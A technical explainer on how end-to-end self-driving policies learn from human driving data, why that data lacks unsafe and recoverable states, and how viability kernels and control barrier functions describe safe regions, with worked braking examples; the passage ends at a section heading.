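# Learning safe driving from data, and the unsafe states that the data leave out

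## What does it mean to learn safe driving from data?

A self-driving car has to turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Engineers long used separate modules to detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. Research has since shifted towards end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network takes in camera images and outputs a path or the controls themselves. The network learns to drive from examples, mostly of people driving well, rather than from hand-written rules. Because good drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, these examples contain little about how to recover from them.

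### A car approaching a slower one

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 80 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second. The *state* is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In this example it is the gap and the two speeds, but a fuller account would also include the road layout, the grip of the surface and the traffic in the next lane. The *state space* is the set of all possible states. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does.

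A careful driver brakes at a steady 1 m/s². The closing speed of 10 m/s falls to zero over 50 metres, and the car settles in 30 metres behind the lorry. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded actions like these by ordinary supervised learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

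where $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the expert did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for the difference between the two. The average runs over the recorded pairs and nothing else. How often each kind of state turns up among them is the *training distribution*. A state that never turns up adds no term to the sum, so nothing in this training corrects what the network would do there.

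Now suppose that the learned policy brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. In an *open-loop* test, the tester shows the policy one recorded moment after another and compares its outputs with the driver's actions. Each error of 0.2 m/s² looks harmless, and the next recorded moment always has the gap that the human left. In *closed loop*, the policy's own actions determine the states it meets next. Unless the policy brakes harder as the gap shrinks, it uses up 62.5 metres of the gap instead of 50, and the car ends up 17.5 metres behind the lorry instead of the driver's 30. Small errors can add up in this way until the car is in states that the recordings lack. Testing on recorded data also leaves out how other traffic would react. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, compares such testing to stepping into a video replay,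 where the surrounding cars move but don't respond to the tested car.

### How developers train driving models now

Behaviour cloning is still the dominant method, according to Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, but it is seldom the only training a network gets. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, describe what they call the de facto recipe. Developers first train a network to imitate logged human driving. At production scale, this takes hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings from several cameras. They then fine-tune the network, either on a smaller set of selected demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. The reinforcement learning may compare the network's paths with recorded ones or run in closed loop in a simulator that renders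 camera images.

Yang and colleagues use the name post-training for everything after the imitation stage. They include methods that copy a stronger teacher policy, learn from pairs of better and worse manoeuvres, or leave the network unchanged and pick the best of several candidate paths while the car is driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) divides the work in much the same way, with imitation supplying a competent baseline and later training addressing rare, high-consequence situations. One reason for the later stage is that more demonstrations alone bring diminishing returns, as *OPTED* (2026) argues.

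Waymo has moved further from human examples. It reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on manual driving data and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. An automated critic flags poor driving in the driverless miles, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation. Some research systems, such as *DriveZero* (2026) and *TerraTransfer*, learn to drive from simulated practice, without imitating human drivers. The developers of all these methods have a stake in showing that imitation falls short, but they agree that it is weakest in situations that the recordings seldom contain.

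### What the records contain

Ordinary driving logs are by far the largest source of data, and nearly all the driving in them is routine. To build *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of difficult situations, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for rare and demanding events. An automated filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then discarded about 70 per cent of that, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the original driving.

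A log of this kind shows what careful drivers do, but seldom what they would do after a mistake. It may hold thousands of approaches in which a driver eases off 80 metres behind a lorry, but hardly any in which a driver looks up from a phone 7.5 metres behind it, still closing at 10 m/s. Without braking, that driver would hit the lorry in three quarters of a second, and avoiding it requires braking at 6.7 m/s². A demonstration also gives the network a path to copy without marking which nearby paths are dangerous, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*. They searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that were between 0.3 and 1 metre from the expert's path on average but that an automatic driving score rated zero, and found at least one for 85.8 per cent of the training samples.

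Near-crash records come closer to recordings of drivers recovering from danger. The largest collection described here comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), an American study that fitted the cars of about 3,400 volunteers with cameras, radar and accelerometers between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016) explain in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* how analysts found the events. Algorithms scanned 5,512,900 trip files for signs such as braking at 0.65 g or more, and people checked the flagged events on video. They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or about one event for every 1,300 files.

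McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, define a near-crash as an unplanned event in which someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, and avoids it. The time available is often two seconds or less. They note that there is no impact from which to measure how bad the situation was, and that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to. A policy that cloned these records would copy the overreaction too. Near-crash records also leave out drivers who tried the same swerve and failed, because those events are recorded as crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which drew on 2,000 SHRP 2 events rated by hand, found near-crashes informative about moderate and severe crashes and left extreme ones to further work. That finding is about estimating risk and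 doesn't show how well a policy would learn from near-crashes.

Crash records come in two forms. The General Estimates System, a national American sample on which Hankey and colleagues modelled their own coding, draws on police reports, which rest on site visits, reconstruction and interviews after the event. These reports can establish that a driver ran into a lorry on a wet road, but they don't record what the driver saw and did from moment to moment. Instrumented cars do. *A Machine Learning Framework for Automated Accident Detection* used 546 SHRP 2 crashes with synchronised sensor series. Even in these data, a "crash" can be as minor as a tyre clipping the kerb in a tight turn. And however detailed the record, it contains an action that failed. Another action might have worked, or the collision might already have been unavoidable. A policy can learn the right action only if someone supplies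 it from outside the record.

Human ratings of manoeuvres are an attempt to do roughly that. In *WOD-E2E*, raters find the moment when a rare event requires a decision. A motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to a dozen or fewer, and the raters choose three and score each from 0 to 10. Every path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency, with extra deductions at the rater's discretion when faults coincide. The scale is coarse. Under the rule as written, a path with a single safety fault keeps 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Raters also judge each path against what the other road users did in the recording, so they do not see how anyone would have reacted to it. All the candidate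 paths start from the recorded car's state, so the ratings cover more actions than the recording does but add no new starting states.

Takeover records add unsafe states that other driving data leave out. They capture the moments when a human expert takes control from a driving model, so each correction starts from the state the model had reached. *TakeAD* (2025) trains a policy by imitation, then uses takeover records to improve it.

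### Unfamiliar scenes and off-course states

Developers tend to call every rare difficulty an "edge case", which conflates whether the model can handle safe situations it has not seen before with whether it can recover from states that safe drivers avoid.

An *unfamiliar scene* is a situation that the model misinterprets, though the car could easily handle it physically. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead with open lanes beside it. Turning round or taking another street requires no special driving skill, but a model that plans using only free space would drive past the fire. Waymo's remedy is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which can recognise the fire and prompt a change of route. A police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision poses the same kind of problem.

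An *off-course state* is a physical state, such as too fast or too close, that careful driving rarely visits and that calls for correction. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA deliberately put a simulated car into such states. They let a behaviour-cloned policy drive a route with two right-angle turns in the CARLA driving simulator, and occasionally overrode its steering with a 30-degree command for 0.3 seconds. After the second override, the policy failed to recover and the car hit the guardrail. The scene was not difficult, but the car was in the wrong place on the road and pointing the wrong way. Another policy, which the team had trained to steer back towards states seen in human driving, finished the route. This single illustrated run is little evidence of how often cloned policies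 fail, but it separates the effect of an off-course state from that of a difficult scene.

The two gaps can overlap, since a model that misreads a scene may well end up too fast or too close, but they need different remedies. Waymo describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control, so the tool that recognises a burning car would be of little help to a car with under two seconds to brake. Collecting rare scenes also does not automatically supply off-course states. *WOD-E2E* sorts its events mainly by what is on the road or by manoeuvre, such as construction zones, cyclists, debris or lane changes. Some of its clips include hard braking and swerving, but a car can pass a construction zone without ever being off course.

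### Between the examples and beyond them

*Interpolation* means answering for a case that lies among the recorded ones, and *extrapolation* means answering for one outside them. Suppose the recordings contain approaches with gaps from 40 to 100 metres and closing speeds from 5 to 12 m/s, in many combinations. A gap of 70 metres at 9 m/s falls in the middle, and a smooth curve through the neighbouring examples will probably give a sensible answer. The phone user's state, 7.5 metres at 10 m/s, falls outside. Each number is common on its own, since cars stand 7.5 metres apart in queues and close at 10 m/s from far back, but the recordings lack the combination.

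Extrapolation is hazardous because different rules can fit the same data. If every recorded driver brakes at about 1 m/s², a network could learn to brake at 1 m/s² whenever it closes on a slower vehicle, or to brake as hard as the remaining distance requires. Both rules give the same answers on the recorded approaches, so the training objective cannot favour either. At 7.5 metres, the first rule gives 1 m/s² and the second at least 6.7 m/s². Real drivers vary more than this, which helps to tell the rules apart, but only within the range over which they vary. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is also less precise for camera images, because there is no simple way to measure whether one image lies between two others. It matters whether the network has learned to represent the new case as similar to old ones, which is hard to check in advance.

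Rowe and colleagues hold that logged data cover too few states, that this makes policies brittle outside normal human driving, and that more data of the same sort will not fix it. The difficulty depends on the remaining states as well: they must make up a larger part of the state space and need different behaviour. The figures from Waymo and SHRP 2 support the claim that the data are narrow, but they do not establish how large the rest of the state space is or how much of it matters, because many conceivable states are ones that no car would ever reach or no driver could survive. Even where different behaviour is needed, a policy may not need examples of it. A network that had learned the relation between distance, speed and braking would respond correctly at 7.5 metres without ever having seen it done.

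## Which driving states are safe, which are recoverable, and how large is each region?

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a wall, can still stop with 25 metres to spare, so a policy that brakes too gently there can learn to brake harder. At the same speed 24 metres from the wall, braking cannot prevent a collision, and the policy can only usefully learn to avoid reaching that state. How much useful information is missing from records of careful driving therefore depends on how many dangerous states there are and how many of them a driver could still escape.

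### When a crash is already certain

Suppose a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle and can brake but not steer. Its state is its speed $v$ and the gap $g$ to the obstacle. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 8 m/s² as a vehicle's maximum deceleration. Braking at that rate, the car needs $v^2/(2\times 8)=v^2/16$ metres to stop.

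The *failure set*, $C$, contains every state that must never occur. Here, those are the states with a negative gap, where the car has run into the obstacle. Stopping with the bumper just touching counts as safe. At 20 m/s with 24 metres left, the car is still outside $C$, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. A controller that only checks for a collision at the next instant would detect the danger only after the collision had become unavoidable.

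Viability theory, the mathematics of staying within constraints, deals with this by looking at the whole future. The *viability kernel* contains all states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever:

$$V=\{s_0:\ \text{some actions } a_0,a_1,\dots\ \text{keep } s_t\notin C\ \text{for all } t\ge 0\}$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe the kernel as the largest safe set. With the right actions a system can stay inside it indefinitely, but once outside, it fails within finite time whatever it does. An *inevitable collision state* lies outside the kernel although no collision has happened yet:

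$$I=\{s\notin C:\ s\notin V\}$$

In the braking example, these are the states with $0\le g<v^2/16$. A stopped car stays safe in this example only because nothing else moves. On a motorway, another vehicle might hit it from behind, so the kernel also depends on what counts as failure and on what other drivers do.

Yan and colleagues look for inevitable collisions in recorded traffic. For each moment of a trip, their program searches for a combination of braking, accelerating and steering, within the limits of tyre grip, that keeps the car clear of all other vehicles for the next two seconds. If it finds none, the collision counts as inevitable. Because the trip is over, the program can use the paths that the other vehicles actually took.

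They tested this on a crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a car entering the roundabout failed to give way to one already circulating. The program found a point before the impact after which the circulating car could no longer avoid the collision. Time to collision, a common warning measure, divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed. It gave no warning because it did not treat the entering car as a vehicle ahead. Two other measures, both more elaborate, gave warnings 0.7 and 0.5 seconds before the collision became unavoidable.

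The program's result is based on the assumption that the other driver would have done the same thing whatever the circulating car did. A two-second search can also miss an inevitable crash at high speed. For example, a car that starts braking fully at 40 m/s, 95 metres from a wall, travels 64 metres in two seconds, so the search finds no collision. The car is then still moving at 24 m/s and needs 36 metres to stop, but only 31 remain.

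Whether a collision is avoidable also matters legally. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) cite a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act that requires automated vehicles to have an accident-prevention system and sets priorities for cases in which some harm is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues warn against giving up while a collision is still avoidable, and against recognising an unavoidable one too late to prepare for the impact.

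### What a particular policy can handle

The viability kernel describes the best possible driver. Now give the car a weaker policy, which waits one second and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels $v$ metres while waiting and $v^2/(2\times 2)$ metres while braking, so it stops in time only if

$$g\ \ge\ v+\frac{v^2}{4}$$

At 20 m/s it needs 120 metres, where the best possible driver needs 25. The *feasible set* of a policy $\pi$ contains the states from which that policy stays safe for ever. The *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which other actions could bring the car safely back into it. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) define them in essence as

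$$F_\pi=\{s_0:\ s_t\notin C\ \text{for all } t\ge 0\ \text{when } a_t=\pi(s_t)\}$$

$$R_\pi=\{s_0\notin F_\pi:\ \text{some actions lead safely from } s_0 \text{ to } F_\pi\ \text{in finite time}\}$$

Their definitions assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so strictly, the state in the braking example should also include how much of the policy's one-second wait has passed. To keep the example simple, the wait starts whenever the policy takes control.

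If the car starts at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, and only the policy controls it, the car travels 20 metres before the policy brakes, slows gently over the other 30 and hits the obstacle at 16.7 m/s. If something other than the policy brakes at 8 m/s² first, the gap at any later speed $v$ is $25+v^2/16$. The policy can safely take over once that gap reaches $v+v^2/4$, which happens after 1.35 seconds of hard braking, at about 9.2 m/s with 30.3 metres left.

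The driver who looked up from a phone 7.5 metres behind a lorry, closing at 10 m/s, was also in the recoverable set. The lorry's speed is steady, so we can use the closing speed as $v$. The policy would need 35 metres to slow to the lorry's speed, while full braking would need 6.25 metres. The driver therefore had 1.25 metres to spare, or an eighth of a second at that closing speed.

Viable states outside the feasible set are not always recoverable. In the braking example they are, because any car that stops in time ends up in a state the policy can handle. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy spaceship with five states, numbered from 1 at the top to 5, which is a crash. Gravity is stronger near the ground. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but its thrusters can no longer prevent a crash. In state 3 only one action keeps it from falling further,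 and no action takes it back up. If a policy could cope only with states 1 and 2, state 3 would be viable but not recoverable.

Guan and Li found the same thing in a simple simulation of a motorway with a slip road and a construction zone. The car moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy controlled only its sideways movement. The policy steered towards the centre of the main carriageway when the car was near it, and away from it everywhere else. From some states on the slip road, the car could stay safe but could not get back to the region that the policy could handle. The policy would need to be able to drive in those states too, because teaching it to return to familiar driving would not help.

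### How to compute the regions

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, set out the standard way to compute a viability kernel. Start with all states that have not failed, then repeatedly remove every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list:

$$K^0=\{s:\ s\notin C\},\qquad K^{n+1}=\{s\in K^n:\ f(s,a)\in K^n\ \text{for some action } a\}$$

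where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. With one-second steps, the braking example is small enough to do by hand. A car at 40 m/s travels at least 36 metres in the first second, even with full braking, so the first round removes every gap below 36 metres at that speed. The second round removes the gaps from which the car survives one second but not two, which raises the limit to 64 metres. Later rounds raise it to 84, 96 and 100. After that nothing changes, because the car has stopped, and the formula gives the same distance: $40^2/16=100$.

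Guan and Li find a policy's feasible set by running the same procedure but checking only the action the policy would take. They find the recoverable set by working outwards from the feasible set, first adding states from which one action leads back to it, then states from which two actions do, and so on. They use the result to correct a policy only where a correction can help.

This works well with two coordinates, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 values per coordinate, a grid has 10,000 points for two coordinates and a trillion for six. Six vehicles, each described by two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, would require $10^{48}$ points.

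Liniger and Lygeros worked with miniature racing cars about 10 centimetres long, on a track 37 centimetres wide. For planning, they reduced their full car model from six coordinates to four: two for position, one for heading and one for a choice among 129 combinations of constant velocities. Even with four coordinates, the standard method took about 5 hours on a grid of 65.5 million points, spaced 4 centimetres apart, and about 12 hours on a finer grid of 157 million.

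A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, so a kernel computed for the points does not guarantee safety between them. Liniger and Lygeros therefore also computed a *discriminating kernel*, which accounts for the rounding error. It includes a state only if, for every possible rounding error, some action keeps the car inside the kernel. The same method can represent physical disturbances, although it assumes that the driver knows the current disturbance when choosing an action. The computation took about 44 and 110 hours. Both kinds of kernel guarantee safety only for the model from which they were computed. In simulations with the full car model, planners that used them still left the track in up to 6 of 10,000 time steps, compared with 10 for a planner that used neither.

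### How large each region is

Let the speed in the braking example range from 0 to 40 m/s and the gap from 0 to 100 metres. The rectangle of possible states has an area of $40\times 100=4{,}000$. The area of the lost states, from which a collision is inevitable, is

$$\int_0^{40}\frac{v^2}{16}\,dv=\frac{40^3}{48}\approx 1{,}333$$

or 33 per cent of the total. The policy needs more than 100 metres at speeds above $\sqrt{404}-2\approx 18.1$ m/s, so the area of its feasible set is

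$$\int_0^{18.1}\left(100-v-\frac{v^2}{4}\right)dv\approx 1{,}810-164-494=1{,}152$$

which is 29 per cent. The remaining 1,515, or 38 per cent, is recoverable.

The unsafe region is much larger than the safe one for the policy, but only half as large for the best possible driver. If nothing intervenes, the policy crashes from 71 per cent of the states, whereas the best possible driver would crash from 33 per cent. Nearly half of the policy's failures are therefore in states that no training could make survivable.

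Even these ratios depend on choices about the example, as changing one thing at a time shows:

| States counted | Feasible | Recoverable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 40 m/s, gap up to 100 m | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| Gap up to 200 m | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Gap up to 1,000 m | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Policy brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 2 | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| Slippery road, maximum braking 4 m/s² | 29% | 18% | 53% |
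| Equal steps of speed squared instead of speed | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Four separate gaps, one shared speed | 16% | 25% | 59% |

Doubling the range of gaps adds another 4,000 to the total area, all of it survivable. The lost area stays at 1,333, so its share halves even though the car and the policy have not changed. With a range of a kilometre, the policy appears to handle nearly every state.

A better policy turns recoverable states into feasible ones but cannot rescue lost states, because the brakes and the road determine which states are lost. On a slippery road, gentle braking at 2 m/s² still works where it did before, but hard braking rescues fewer cars, so half of the recoverable states become lost.

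The percentages can be arbitrary because they depend on the scale, and speed is no more correct a scale than speed squared, which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. Switching to speed squared leaves the states, the road and the driver unchanged, but equal steps on the new scale give more weight to high speeds. The lost share therefore rises from a third to a half, and the feasible share falls from 29 to 10 per cent.

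The last row of the table comes closest to supporting a general claim that unsafe states outnumber safe ones. Suppose that four obstacles stand ahead of the car, each somewhere between 0 and 100 metres away, and that the car must stop before all of them. At speed $v$, the share of arrangements that full braking can handle is $(1-v^2/1600)^4$. Averaged over all speeds, this comes to $128/315$, or 41 per cent, which leaves 59 per cent lost. The corresponding average for the policy is

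$$\frac{1}{40}\int_0^{18.1}\left(1-\frac{v+v^2/4}{100}\right)^4dv\approx 0.16$$

With ten obstacles, 73 per cent of the states would be lost. Drivers in real traffic must satisfy many conditions at once, and few random combinations of speed and gaps satisfy them all. But these figures are calculated as if every combination were equally likely. Drivers slow down when the road ahead is crowded, so the worst combinations are among those they avoid most.

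The same problem affects test results. Zhao and colleagues discuss giving each test scenario a "coverage volume" and measuring the share of the required tests that a vehicle completes safely. They note that some scenarios allow no safe outcome, for instance because an obstacle is too close, and that testers must identify these separately. If tests were spaced evenly over the states in the 100-metre example, a perfect driver would pass only two-thirds of them.

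### Shares in more realistic models

Which states are safe also depends on steering. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of labelling the states around an obstacle as safe or unsafe. They wanted the labels to train a *control barrier function*, which is non-negative on a chosen safe set and restricts a vehicle's actions so that it never leaves that set. Such functions are usually learned from geometric labels, under which a state is safe if the vehicle is outside the obstacle. Vamsi and colleagues labelled a state safe only if the vehicle could still avoid hitting the obstacle.

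They sampled 12,000 states with various headings, speeds, sideways slips and rates of turn. For each state they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres over 1.5 seconds: three strengths of braking combined with six ways of steering, plus four swerves at full throttle. They counted a state as safe if at least one manoeuvre avoided a collision. By this test 10.95 per cent of the states were unsafe, compared with 8.57 per cent when judged by geometry alone. In 2.60 per cent of the states that looked safe by geometry, none of the 22 manoeuvres avoided a collision.

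That is far below the 33 per cent of the braking example, but the two figures measure different things. The sampled variables match the simulated F1TENTH car in the paper's racing tests, which is a tenth the size of a real car and raced at 3.5 and 4 m/s. Many of the sampled states would have the car pointing past the obstacle or away from it, and the car could swerve as well as brake. In the braking example, every car heads straight for the obstacle at up to 144 km/h. The percentage also depends on how far from the obstacle the sample extends, just as it depended on the range of gaps in the braking example.

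The share of apparently safe states that were already committed rose from 0.34 per cent below 1 m/s to 4.37 per cent above 4 m/s. At 1 m/s, the boundary of the unsafe region nearly coincided with the obstacle, while at 5 m/s it extended about 1.5 metres towards an approaching car. That is close to the distance a car needs to stop from 5 m/s when braking at 9.8 m/s², which is about 1.3 metres.

The share of states that count as committed also depends on the manoeuvres simulated. It was 6.53 per cent of the apparently safe states with only one manoeuvre and 2.61 per cent with 18, and adding more made almost no difference. A test that assumes too little skill will therefore overstate how many states are committed.

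Liniger and Lygeros found that only about 35 per cent of the grid points within the boundaries of their miniature track were viable. The other 65 per cent or so had not yet failed but were bound to, compared with under 3 per cent in the other study. Liniger and Lygeros's grid included every heading at every position, and a car facing the barrier at speed has little room to turn on a 37-centimetre track. Neither study's figure is an estimate for full-sized cars in traffic.

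### How often cars enter these states, and how they get there

A region's share of the state space can differ from the share of time that cars spend in it. Yan and colleagues note that dangerous moments are far rarer than safe ones in real driving, which is consistent with the rarity of crashes and near-crashes in the SHRP 2 study. They needed trips that ended in crashes for their tests, so they used a simulator that makes other vehicles behave adversarially. Their dataset has 50 trips with a crash and 5,000 without. They chose this ratio, so it doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

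Rare states still matter if one mistake can lead to them, but a car that gets into danger gradually passes through the recoverable set before it reaches the lost region. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 130 metres from a stationary obstacle, is in a state where the policy can still stop in time. If the car doesn't brake, it leaves the feasible set after half a second, when the gap falls below 120 metres. It then spends 4.75 seconds in the recoverable set, until the gap falls below 25 metres and a crash becomes inevitable. A driver that reacts properly at any point during those 4.75 seconds never enters the lost region. When the car gets into danger gradually like this, a policy doesn't need to learn about lost states, however many there are, except perhaps how to make an impact less severe.

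The range of safe actions also shrinks gradually towards the edge of the viability kernel. Heim and colleagues measure this with a *safety measure*, $\Lambda(s)$, the volume of actions available in a state that keep the system within the kernel. In the braking example, suppose the car chooses a braking rate between 0 and 8 m/s² and holds it for one second. At 20 m/s with 45 metres or more to stop, any choice leaves the car viable, so $\Lambda$ has its full value of 8. At 40 metres the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or harder, which leaves a range of 6.3. At 30 metres the range is 2.3, and at 25 metres only full braking keeps the car viable. A policy that is slightly wrong about how hard to brake would still avoid a crash at 40 metres but not at 25, though both states are viable.

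Heim and colleagues also showed that a program can learn this measure by trial and error, without a model of the system. For a version of their spaceship example with continuous heights and thrusts, the estimate was close to correct after 250 trials, 8 per cent of which ended in failure. They recommend the method for systems where failures are costly but not critical, which rules out learning the measure with real cars on public roads. They also name scaling to more dimensions as a key challenge.

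A sudden event can put a car in the recoverable or lost region without a gradual approach. Suppose a car is doing 15 m/s with 100 metres of clear road, well over the 71 metres that the policy needs. If a van pulls out and stops 40 metres ahead, the new state is recoverable, because full braking takes 14 metres. If the van stops 10 metres ahead, the car is immediately in the lost region. Guan and Li call a disturbance recoverable if it leaves the car in either the feasible or the recoverable set, so only the van at 10 metres is unrecoverable.

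Whether a car can recover from a disturbance depends partly on what it was doing beforehand. If an obstacle could appear 10 metres ahead at any moment, a car limited to 12.6 m/s could always stop in time with full braking. The policy that waits a second and brakes gently would have to stay below 4.6 m/s to stop in time without help. If an obstacle could appear at any distance, no moving car would be safe, so any useful calculation has to assume something about what other road users will do. Careful drivers make such assumptions when they slow down beside parked cars, and formal safety rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety make them explicit.

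## How far does learning from safe driving reach across safe situations?

Even a car that never gets into danger will meet safe situations missing from its training data, such as an ordinary gap at an unusual speed. Whether its policy handles them depends on how much can be inferred from a recorded state about the states near it. Researchers have proved, under strict assumptions, that learning from safe demonstrations can keep a vehicle safe within the region the demonstrations cover. These proofs do not extend to a full driving model in traffic. For such models, the evidence comes from measuring how performance changes as the training data grow.

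### A proof from safe demonstrations

A control barrier function, $h$, restricts a vehicle's actions to keep it in the safe set, where $h\ge 0$. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s=\phi(s,a)$ when the vehicle takes action $a$. In its simplest form, the restriction is

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\phi(s,a)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The vehicle may approach the edge quickly when it is deep inside the set, where $h$ is large, but $h$ must not decrease at the edge, where it is zero.

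For a car closing on a lorry that holds a steady speed, a suitable function follows from physics. If the gap is $g$, the closing speed is $v$ and full braking is 8 m/s², then $h=g-v^2/16$ is the distance to spare under full braking. When the car brakes at rate $a$, $h$ falls at the rate $v(1-a/8)$. If $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha h$, with $\alpha=0.2$ per second, a car closing at 10 m/s must brake at 1 m/s² or more when the gap is 50 metres, at 5.8 when it is 20 metres and at 7.8 when it is 7.5 metres. The rule is stricter than necessary, since 6.7 m/s² would be enough at 7.5 metres, but it keeps $h$ above zero.

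Few driving problems have such a simple formula, so Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, build $h$ from recordings of safe behaviour. They start with pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ of states and expert actions, and put a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every recorded state. Together the balls form the covered region, $D$, which must not contain any collision states. If a recorded state lies too close to one, they shrink $\varepsilon$ or drop the record.

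Next they surround $D$ with a thin layer and label every state in it unsafe. A computer picks these states, so no one has to crash to supply them. The data don't show that these states are dangerous, only that the demonstrations stop there. Suppose the recorded approaches to the lorry cover gaps from 40 to 100 metres. A car 38 metres away and closing at 8 m/s might then fall in the layer, although braking at 0.84 m/s² would keep it safe.

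The third step is to find a smooth function that satisfies

$$h(s_i)\ge\gamma_1,\qquad h(s_j)\le-\gamma_2,\qquad \nabla h(s_i)\cdot\phi(s_i,a_i)+\alpha h(s_i)\ge\gamma_3$$

Here $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are positive safety margins. The function must be positive by a margin at recorded states well inside $D$ and negative by a margin at sampled states $s_j$ in the layer. The expert's action must also satisfy the barrier condition by a margin at every recorded state.

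These constraints apply only at single points. To extend them to the states in between, the proof uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $L$ such that the function never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. If $h$ is at most $-0.3$ at each sampled state in the layer, and no state in the layer is more than 0.033 from a sample, then $h$ stays negative throughout the layer as long as its slope is below about 9. Those are the values from a two-dimensional example in the paper. The same reasoning carries the other constraints from the recorded states to their neighbours, and each one limits how far apart the records may be:

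$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\gamma_1}{L_h},\qquad \varepsilon\le\frac{\gamma_3}{L_q}$$

where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$ and $L_q$ that of the left side of the barrier condition. In the example, $\gamma_3$ was 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.017, so $L_q$ could be no more than 0.6. A function that changes abruptly needs denser data.

If all the conditions hold, the set $H=\{s:\ h(s)\ge 0\}$ lies inside $D$ and is *invariant*, which means that a vehicle that starts in $H$ always has an action that satisfies the barrier condition, and it stays in $H$ as long as it takes such actions. Between $H$ and the edge of $D$, actions that satisfy the same condition bring the vehicle back towards $H$. The method therefore guarantees some recovery, but only from states that the demonstrations cover.

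### What the proof leaves out

The certified set can be much smaller than the set of safe states. In the two-dimensional example, every state with both coordinates at or below 1 was safe. The demonstrations formed a ring, and the certified set was a narrower ring with about half the area of $D$. The method also labelled safe states in the hole of the ring as unsafe. Robey and colleagues offer a variant that drops such labels when every path out of the enclosed region must pass through the certified set.

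The designer must supply the information about danger that the demonstrations lack, by specifying which states count as collisions and providing the equations of motion, $\phi$. A program can then use those equations to check that the expert's action at one state would still work at an untried state a distance $\varepsilon$ away. Behaviour cloning doesn't use such equations, so a cloned network could match every expert action in the same records and still come with no guarantee about the states between them.

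Engineers know the equations of motion for a car on dry tarmac well, but they have none like them for other drivers. Robey and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their second example, in which two simulated aircraft flew towards each other, because one controller steered both. For every starting position the researchers tried, the learned functions kept the aircraft apart, including when the demonstrations came from people playing a video game. The researchers report checking all the conditions of the theorem only for the two-dimensional example, so the aircraft result rests on experiments and lacks the same guarantee.

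In the two-dimensional example, vehicles that started well outside $D$ also reached the certified set. Robey and colleagues suggest that smoothness lets the learned function generalise beyond the demonstrations. However, the example is forgiving because, without control input, the state drifts towards the centre of the ring, which helps any vehicle that starts outside it. When a car is closing on a lorry, the drift instead carries it towards a collision.

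They also advise the people giving the demonstrations to show how to move away from the unsafe set, because the barrier condition is easiest to satisfy where the expert is heading back into the safe set. Routine driving contains few such moments near the real limits of safety, so a barrier function learned from it would certify only a region well inside those limits.

### Adding a camera

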